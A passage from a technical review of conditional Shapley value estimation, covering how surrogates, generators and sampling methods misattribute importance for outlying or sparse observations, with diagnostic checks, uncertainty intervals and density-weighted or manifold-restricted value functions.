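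### A rare value of an irrelevant feature

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a surrogate trained on a large table still makes this kind of error. They added a noise feature, independent of all the other features, to the bicycle-rental and census data. Its values came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean was 0 with probability 0.999 and 10 otherwise. They trained the surrogate on the full training sets, in which only about 15 bicycle records and 33 census records had noise values from the distribution with mean 10.

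Zhao and colleagues then compared the average absolute attributions for 100 predictions with ordinary noise values and 100 with values from the distant cluster. The noise feature should receive zero attribution in either case, but on both data sets the surrogate gave it high importance when its value came from the distant cluster. The paper shows the sizes of the attributions only in a chart.

Simple averaging alone would produce part of this error. The mean of 15 random predictions typically differs from the overall mean by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A surrogate that learned the mean of its 15 distant bicycle records would therefore include this chance difference in its estimate as if it were a real effect. When other features are also known, even fewer of the 15 records are similar, and the estimates become noisier.

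A straight-line regression on the noise feature would be more accurate here than a neural network, with a typical error of about 0.08 standard deviations at a value of 10, because it uses every row to estimate one slope. A neural network is flexible enough to learn curved relationships, so it can also fit the few distant rows separately.

Zhao and colleagues argue that generative networks can overfit in sparse regions too, but this experiment tested only a surrogate.

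### Does a larger table solve the problem?

Yeh and colleagues studied an even more extreme observation. Their model is f(x) = 10x1 − 10x2, and the data have three independent standard normal features. The observation to explain is (3, −3, 10), for which f predicts 60. The correct attributions are 30 for x1, 30 for x2 and 0 for x3, which f ignores.

When only x1 is known, a local average gives an estimate of v({1}) close to the correct value of 30, because a large table contains other rows with x1 near 3. But no other rows have x3 near 10, so the estimate of v({3}) is close to 60, the prediction for the outlier itself. If every coalition that includes x3 gets an estimate of 60 and the others are correct, x3 receives 30 and the two relevant features receive only 15 each.

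Yeh and colleagues measured the ratio of the attribution for x3 to the average attribution for x1 and x2, which should be zero. The ratio was 1 with exact matching. With their surrogate, it was above 1 at around 1,000 rows and still above 1 at 100,000 (also printed as "100,0000" in their appendix, probably a typo). They see this as following from their proof that a perfectly fitted surrogate reproduces exact matching.

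The surrogate in this test was a nearest-neighbour regression, which averages f over the closest rows, and not a neural network, so its failure does not show that a neural surrogate would also fail with 100,000 rows. A straight-line regression of f on x3 would typically miss v({3}) by about 7 with 1,000 rows, because the outlier would tilt the line, but by less than 0.5 with 100,000. It would succeed with the larger sample because the true relationship between x3 and the prediction is a flat line, but an analyst would not know this in advance.

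The ratio did fall to nearly zero with more than 10,000 rows when Yeh and colleagues placed a normal distribution around each row and sampled from the resulting mixture. They conclude that sampling is preferable to a surrogate for sparse continuous data. The result is weak evidence for a trained generator such as VAEAC, which they did not test. It is unclear why more rows helped, because the largest of 100,000 standard normal values is usually only about 4.4, so the larger table still had no rows near x3 = 10.

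### Falling back on the average

In the examples so far, the outlier is in the training table, so a flexible estimator can copy it. If the outlier is new, the output depends on how the estimator behaves away from its training data.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' outputs often move toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. They trained image and text models on eight data sets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data by varying amounts. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so terms that do not depend on the input determined most of the output.

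Such a surrogate would return roughly the average prediction for any coalition containing an unusual value, regardless of the other known features.

Kang and colleagues found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool a network, and their inputs had far more values than a typical table has columns. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes another possibility, in which a regression network without normalisation layers (layers that rescale the signals inside it) continues the last straight-line trend it learned. A surrogate for a table with ten columns might behave either way.

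The table shows how each behaviour would affect the attributions for Yeh and colleagues' observation, assuming the estimates are correct for all coalitions without x3.

| Behaviour when x3 = 10 is known | φ1 | φ2 | φ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Copies the outlier's prediction of 60 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Falls back on the average prediction of 0 | 35 | 35 | −10 |
| Adds an accidental slope of 0.5 per unit of x3 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 3.3 |

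The irrelevant feature receives a large positive attribution if the surrogate reproduces the outlier and a negative one if it returns the average. The negative value arises because v({1}) is 30 but the estimate of v({1, 3}) is 0, so adding x3 appears to cancel the effect of x1. *Exactness at Inference* warns that a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an extreme output.

A generator that falls back on drawing the missing features from their overall distribution should cause smaller errors, because the known features would still enter f unchanged. For the coalition {1, 3}, x1 would stay at 3 and the generated x2 would average 0, giving the correct value of 30.

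This works only because the features in that example are independent. In the running example, if x2 were 4, the correct v({2}) would be 3.2, but a generator that ignored x2 would return the marginal expectation, 0. These are calculations, not experimental results, and a real generator might fail differently for different coalitions. Chen and colleagues point out that a generator's accuracy is hard to check because the number of conditional distributions grows exponentially with the number of features.

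### Larger errors at the edge of the data for every type of estimator

The broadest evidence comes from *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* (Olsen, 2023). The paper examines the errors for individual observations in one simulation from the earlier comparison of six classes of methods, including generative models and surrogates. That simulation had 1,000 training rows, 250 test observations and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features.

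For each test observation, Olsen averaged the absolute error over the eight attributions and measured its Euclidean distance from the mean of the training data. Errors were largest for the observations furthest from the mean, and these same observations had large errors under every method. Methods that assumed the correct distribution had smaller errors, but they were also less accurate far from the mean. Olsen plots this pattern but does not report how much the error rises with distance, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other results. He reports similar patterns in the other simulations.

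Olsen, Glad and colleagues report in *Supplement to A Comparative Study of Methods* that errors were also often higher for extreme observations in data from the skewed, heavy-tailed Burr distribution. They again used 1,000 training rows and 250 test observations, with average correlations from 0.25 to 0.80. VAEAC's good average ranking on these data therefore does not show that it avoids these larger errors.

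Both papers attribute the errors to a lack of similar training rows. That is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot explain the errors of marginal sampling, which ignores how features depend on one another. In the running example, marginal sampling always estimates v({2}) as about 0, but the correct value is 0.8 × x2. Its error is therefore about 0.8 at x2 = 1 and about 3.2 at x2 = 4, however many rows the table has.

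Even a method that assumes the right form becomes less accurate farther from the center of the data. If a straight-line regression estimates the slope as 0.82 instead of 0.80, it is off by 0.02 at x2 = 1 and by 0.08 at x2 = 4. This could explain why assuming the correct distribution reduced the errors without removing the pattern.

Absolute errors also tend to be larger when a prediction is further from the average because, as Olsen notes, the attributions have to be larger. In his simulation, one part of the formula for the outcome is 0.8(x1x2 + x1x2² + x2x1²), which equals 2.4 when both features are 1 and 16 when both are 2. Absolute errors would therefore rise sharply towards the edge even if every method had the same percentage error everywhere. Olsen considered dividing each error by the prediction's distance from the average, but the result becomes very large for predictions close to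 the average. His study therefore does not show how much of the increase would remain after allowing for larger attributions.

Distance from the mean is also a crude measure of sparsity. In the running example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean. But in a table of 1,000 rows, about 10 are within 0.3 of (2, 2) on both features, and almost certainly none is that close to (2, −2). Olsen points out that the mean is unsuitable as a reference point for data with several clusters, where it may lie in an empty region.

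Despite these errors, most methods identified the truly influential features in three examples that Olsen plots. He concludes that users who only want a rough ranking can be less careful than those who use the attributions in further calculations.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* repeated the simulation with TabPFN and plotted the error for each test observation. At higher correlations, TabPFN version 2 had a few more large errors than version 2.5. The paper does not relate these errors to distance from the centre, so it does not show whether TabPFN is also less accurate far from the centre.

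### When the predictive model is also unreliable

The model being explained, f, also has few examples in sparse regions, because it usually learned from the same table as the estimator or a similar one. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the example of predicting a salary for a 40-year-old with 45 years of experience, a combination created by exchanging values between people. A flexible model has no training examples of this combination, so it will probably predict the average salary for 40-year-olds or for people with 45 years of experience. In the paper's simulations, exchanging values this way greatly increased the models' squared bias at every training size. A model with the correct formula did not have this problem, because it could extrapolate.

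Real people can also have combinations of values that were rare or absent in f's training data. A perfect estimator would then accurately explain an unreliable prediction. Suppose f has ten features and its output is 20 too high for one exact combination of values but correct everywhere else. The attributions must add up to f(x) minus the average prediction, so they include the extra 20, and each feature receives 2 of it. The Shapley values are still correct as an explanation of f, but they would mislead anyone who used them to learn about salaries.

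The conditional expectation can also depend heavily on f's behaviour in sparse regions, even if those regions hardly affect f's overall accuracy. In the running example, x2 exceeds 4 in about 3 rows out of 100,000. Adding 10 to f's output for those rows would raise the average prediction by only 0.0003, but it would raise v({2}) by 10 for each person in those rows.

Yeh and colleagues exploited this in an experiment on the census data. They fine-tuned the predictive model itself in regions with little data, rather than altering the surrogate as in the previous section's test. The new model made the same prediction as the original for over 99% of test points, but the average conditional attribution for sex, which they estimated by sampling, fell by more than half. Avoiding surrogates would therefore not stop attributions from depending on f in sparse regions.

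## Detecting and reducing errors for unusual observations

An analyst can run six checks before relying on the attributions for an unusual observation. The checks appear below roughly in order of effort, and the first two need no retraining.

### Locating the observation in the data

An observation can be ordinary for some coalitions and unusual for others, so the analyst should measure its position separately for each one. If the data form a single cluster, a suitable measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread and correlation of the features:

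$$d_S^2=(x_S-m_S)^\top\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\,(x_S-m_S)$$

Here m_S and Σ_S are the means and covariance matrix of the known features in the training table. In the running example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the centre. When both features are known, the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 6.3 for (2, −2), but when only one feature is known, it is 2 for either observation.

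If the data have several clusters, it is better to count the training rows close to the observation on the known features. These counts fall quickly as more features become known. About 24% of rows are within 0.3 standard deviations of the centre on one normally distributed feature, but fewer than one row in 1,000 is that close on each of five independent features of this kind. A low count is therefore a warning only if typical held-out rows have higher counts for the same coalition.

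This check identifies observations whose estimates are at risk of error, but it can't confirm that those estimates are wrong. A linear estimator may extrapolate correctly to a region with no training data, and an underfitted network may be wrong in the middle of the data.

### Splitting the held-out loss by density

The analyst can also group held-out rows by density and compute MSE_v for each group. Suppose an estimate of v({2}) in the running example is off by 1 for the 1% of rows in the sparsest region and correct elsewhere. With 4,000 held-out rows, the overall score for this coalition rises from 0.36 to 0.37, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance. For the 40 sparsest rows alone, the score rises from 0.36 to about 1.36, with a standard error of 0.2.

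The floor can vary between groups, so a high score in the sparsest group does not prove that the estimator is at fault. If f were x1², the floor for v({2}) would be 0.26 at x2 = 0 and 3.95 at x2 = 2, even for a perfect estimator. Comparing methods within the same group is more useful. A network that scores worse than a linear regression among the sparsest rows is probably overfitting there. The check still misses errors that affect only one or two people.

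### Planting a noise feature and a duplicate

The next two checks add a column whose correct treatment the analyst knows. Both require retraining the estimator but not f, which ignores the new column.

For the noise check, the analyst adds an independent random feature with a few extreme values, as Zhao and colleagues did, and explains the observations that have those values. Any attribution to the feature is an error. The extreme values should be about as rare as the value that makes the real observation unusual. A single random column can correlate with f by chance, so repeating the test with several columns is worthwhile.

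For the duplicate check, the analyst copies a feature, perhaps in different units, and tests whether the original and the copy receive equal conditional attributions. The table shows both checks for the observation (2, 2) in the running example, with the noise feature and the copy of x1 added in separate tests.

| Estimator | Attribution to the noise feature | Gap between x1 and its copy |
|---|---|---|
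| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal sampling | 0 | 2 |
| Memorised training row | 0.67 | 0 |

Marginal sampling ignores all relationships between features, so it passes the noise check but fails the duplicate check. Memorisation gives the opposite results, so the analyst needs both checks. An estimator can pass both and still make errors on the real features, whose relationships may be harder to learn than an exact copy.

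### Refitting the estimator

Training the same network several times with different random seeds shows how much the attributions depend on the starting weights and the order of the training rows. If a feature's attribution changes sign between these runs, the analyst should not interpret it.

Agreement between refits is much weaker evidence because every refit uses the same table and the same kind of network. For example, ten flexible surrogates may all give the irrelevant feature x3 an attribution of 30 for the previous section's observation (3, −3, 10) if that observation is in the training table, or −10 if it is not.

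Refitting the network without the explained observation can reveal whether an attribution depends heavily on that one row, as it does if the attribution moves from 30 to −10. Refitting on bootstrap samples, which draw rows from the table with replacement, is a more general version of this test because each sample has about a 37% chance of omitting any particular row. Neither test reveals bias caused by the network's design.

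### Comparing a generator with a surrogate

Comparing two different methods, the last step of the earlier validation procedure, may reveal errors that refits of the same method share. For example, at (3, −3, 10), a surrogate that falls back on the average assigns −10 to x3, while a generator that falls back on the overall distribution of the missing features assigns 0 to x3.

The two methods can also give the same wrong answer. For the observation (4, 4) in the running example, the same two failures would each give v({2}) as 0 instead of 3.2, resulting in attributions of 4 and 0 instead of 2.4 and 1.6. This is a realistic concern because Olsen found that the same outlying observations had large errors under every method.

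### Changing how the estimator is fitted

**Regularisation and early stopping** often pull estimates for sparse regions towards the average prediction. This helps when the unusual feature is irrelevant. In Zhao and colleagues' outlier example, moving the estimate of v({1}) 90% of the way to the average would reduce the irrelevant feature's attribution from 5 to 0.5. But in the running example, the same adjustment would change a correct estimate of 3.2 at x2 = 4 to 0.32. With so few rows in the sparse region, the analyst cannot easily tell which case applies. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Yeh and colleagues tested different strengths of regularisation on outliers.

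**Training more on important coalitions** can reduce underfitting, as matched masking did for VAEAC, but it doesn't add training data. If only 15 rows contain a rare value, training on them more often may just lead the network to memorise them.

**Grouping correlated features** and treating each group as a single player reduces the number of coalitions that need an estimate. Putting ten features into four groups, for example, reduces it from 1,022 to 14. Gnasso recommends grouping when correlations reach about 0.9. However, a group's attribution need not equal the sum of its members' attributions, which *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) calls an attribution conflict. When x3, an exact copy of x2, was added to the running example, the two features received a total of 1.07, but they would receive 0.8 as a group. Grouping may help with sparse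 observations by removing coalitions that split related features, but it can't add data near a rare value.

**A simpler parametric model** is better supported, because assuming the correct distribution reduced the errors far from the centre in Olsen's simulation. However, analysts do not usually know the correct distribution, and a wrong assumption may matter most in the tails. For example, one of Gnasso's simulations used a Clayton copula, in which two features depend on each other more strongly at low values. A Gaussian copula fitted to these data cannot reproduce that pattern, so it would be least reliable for people with two unusually low values.

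Sampling from a normal distribution around each training row also worked on an outlier in Yeh and colleagues' test, described in the previous section, but that test used one observation and independent features.

Zhao and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by calling for methods that reduce both observation bias and structural bias. Zhao (2025) took this up in a doctoral thesis, *Informative Machine Learning Model Explanation Techniques*, which introduces "a series of refinement methods" and reports that they make Shapley explanations substantially more informative and more robust to adversarial attacks. The abstract does not name the methods or mention a test on sparse observations, so it gives an analyst little reason to prefer them for such observations.

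### Reporting the uncertainty

The easiest uncertainty to report comes from random sampling. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that an attribution can be written as the average of explanations that each fill in the missing features from one reference row. The spread of these explanations gives the average's standard error. For the marginal attribution of x1 in the running example, 100 reference rows give a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.2. This interval doesn't contain the conditional attribution, 1.2, because it covers only the error from using 100 rows instead of the whole population. An interval based on a generator's samples likewise covers only sampling error, not errors in the distribution the generator learned.

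Refits add another source of randomness. Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, study cases where v(S) itself is random, for example because it comes from a model whose training depends on a random seed. They show that these random effects can be absorbed into an ordinary Shapley value with a "noiseless but shifted value function". For repeated fits of an estimator, the result follows from linearity:

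$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_j(\hat v)\bigr]=\phi_j\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat v]\bigr)$$

Averaging the attributions over many refits therefore gives the attributions for the average estimate, not for the true v(S). Suppose the estimates of v({2}) in the running example average 1.4 across refits, with a standard deviation of 0.2, when the correct value is 1.6. φ2 then averages 0.7 instead of 0.8. With 100 refits, the 95% interval for this average is 0.68 to 0.72, and further refits would only narrow it around the wrong value.

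### Confidence intervals for overall importance

Gnasso's 2026 method also accounts for having a limited number of observations. But its intervals are for a feature's overall importance across the data, not its attribution in an individual prediction. The importance is the Shapley value of

$$V(S)=-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v(S))^2\bigr]$$

The expectation on the right is the floor in MSE_v. In the running example, it is 1 when no features are known, 0.36 when only x2 is known and 0 otherwise. The overall importances are therefore 0.68 for x1 and 0.32 for x2, which add up to the variance of f.

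The method works as follows:

1. Divide the data into three parts. For each part, fit a Gaussian copula to the other two and use it to draw missing features for the rows in that part.
2. For each row, measure how much the squared gap between f(x) and the estimated v(S) falls when a feature becomes known, averaged over 30 random orders.
3. Average these contributions over all rows. Their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of rows gives the standard error.

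The simple standard error comes from the influence function, which describes how much each observation moves the estimate. Here, an observation's influence is its contribution minus the average.

Estimating v(S) from a few draws would make the squared gap too large on average. With 20 draws, the excess for S = {2} in the running example would be 0.36/20 = 0.018. Gnasso avoids this by splitting the draws into two batches of ten, computing the gap from each, and multiplying the two gaps. The batches' random errors are independent, so they add nothing to the product on average.

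The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true importance.

| Simulation | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| All features independent | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| The two features have a correlation of 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| The two features have a correlation of 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Clayton dependence, Gaussian copula fitted | 0.80 | 0.88 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is too small, and Gnasso reports that more data do not correct the coverage. He suggests grouping the features or estimating the standard error with a bootstrap.

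The theory behind the intervals assumes continuous features whose joint density stays above some positive minimum throughout a bounded region. This rules out regions where the density fades towards zero, which are the ones that cause problems here. The theory also requires the estimated copula to approach the true one quickly enough as data accumulate, which Gnasso assumes rather than proves.

Extending the method to individual attributions would be difficult. Gnasso notes that this would require weighting by density or averaging over a small neighbourhood of the observation. If the neighbourhood covers 10% of rows on each of five independent features, it contains only one row in 100,000. An analyst can therefore have a good interval for the importance of income across all borrowers and still know very little about the error in one unusual borrower's attribution.

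### Weighting the prediction by data density

Another way to reduce the influence of sparse regions is to change the value function. Yeh and colleagues propose the joint baseline value function:

$$v_J(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

Here x′ is a fixed reference observation that supplies the missing features, and p is the density of the data. An odd prediction for an implausible input has little effect on v_J because it is weighted by p, which is small there. If two models satisfy |f₁ − f₂| × p ≤ ε everywhere, their values of v_J differ by at most ε. Yeh and colleagues prove that there is no comparable guarantee for conditional expectations or for filling in missing features from x′ without weighting by p.

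They tested this on the census model they had altered in sparse regions. The attribution for sex fell only slightly with the joint baseline, but the conditional attribution fell by more than half. They estimated the density by training a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones. In a separate test on photographs, training such a classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate.

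The drawback is that the attributions add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), so they no longer explain f(x) itself. For the observation (2, 2) in the running example, with (0, 0) as the reference, they are about 0.030 for x1 and 0.028 for x2, although the prediction is 2. The model doesn't use x2, but x2 gets almost half the credit because x2 = 2 makes x1 = 2 much more plausible. Taufiq and colleagues give a more extreme case, with independent standard normal features and f(x) = exp(x1²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x1, so the only feature that f uses gets zero attribution.

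The method is also poorly suited to explaining predictions for unusual people. At (2, −2), f(x)p(x) is about one billionth, so the attributions add up to almost zero even though the prediction is 2. The census test shows that the method protects against changes to f in sparse regions, but it doesn't show that the explanations are useful for people in those regions.

### Restricting marginal draws to the data manifold

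Taufiq and colleagues' value function from the surrogate section, called ManifoldShap, keeps the units of f but uses only completed inputs in a region Z where data are reasonably common:

$$v_Z(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\big|\,do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\bigr]$$

The notation do(X_S = x_S) means setting the known features instead of observing them. In the simplest case, the formula amounts to marginal sampling that discards draws outside Z. Taufiq and colleagues suggest defining Z as the region above a minimum density or as the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the data.

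In the earlier example, Z was the region where x1 is within 1.2 of 0.8 × x2, and v_Z({2}) was about 1.05 for the observation (2, 2). The attributions are therefore about 1.47 and 0.53, between the marginal and conditional attributions.

Changes to f outside Z do not affect these attributions, and a change of at most δ inside Z alters v_Z by at most δ. However, ManifoldShap violates the dummy property for f, since x2 receives an attribution of 0.53 even though f does not use it. A larger region reduces this unwanted attribution but includes more of f's unreliable predictions.

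Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off with f(x) = x1 and a correlation of 0.85. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature, x2, first for 4% of 500 observations, the conditional version did so for more than 30%, and the marginal version for none. They then changed f only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. After this change, the marginal version ranked x2 first for more than half of the observations, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%. They used the marginal attributions of the original model as the correct answer, so the comparison favours methods close to the marginal version.

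As with the joint baseline, these tests changed f in sparse regions but did not focus on explaining observations there. ManifoldShap requires the explained observation to be inside Z, and (2, −2) is not. Widening the limit from 1.2 to 3.7 would include it, but v_Z({2}) would then be about −0.04, almost the same as the marginal value of 0. Explaining an unusual observation inside Z can also require many draws. For (4, 4) with the original limit, only about 2% of the draws for S = {2} fall inside Z, so 100 usable draws require about 4,400 attempts.
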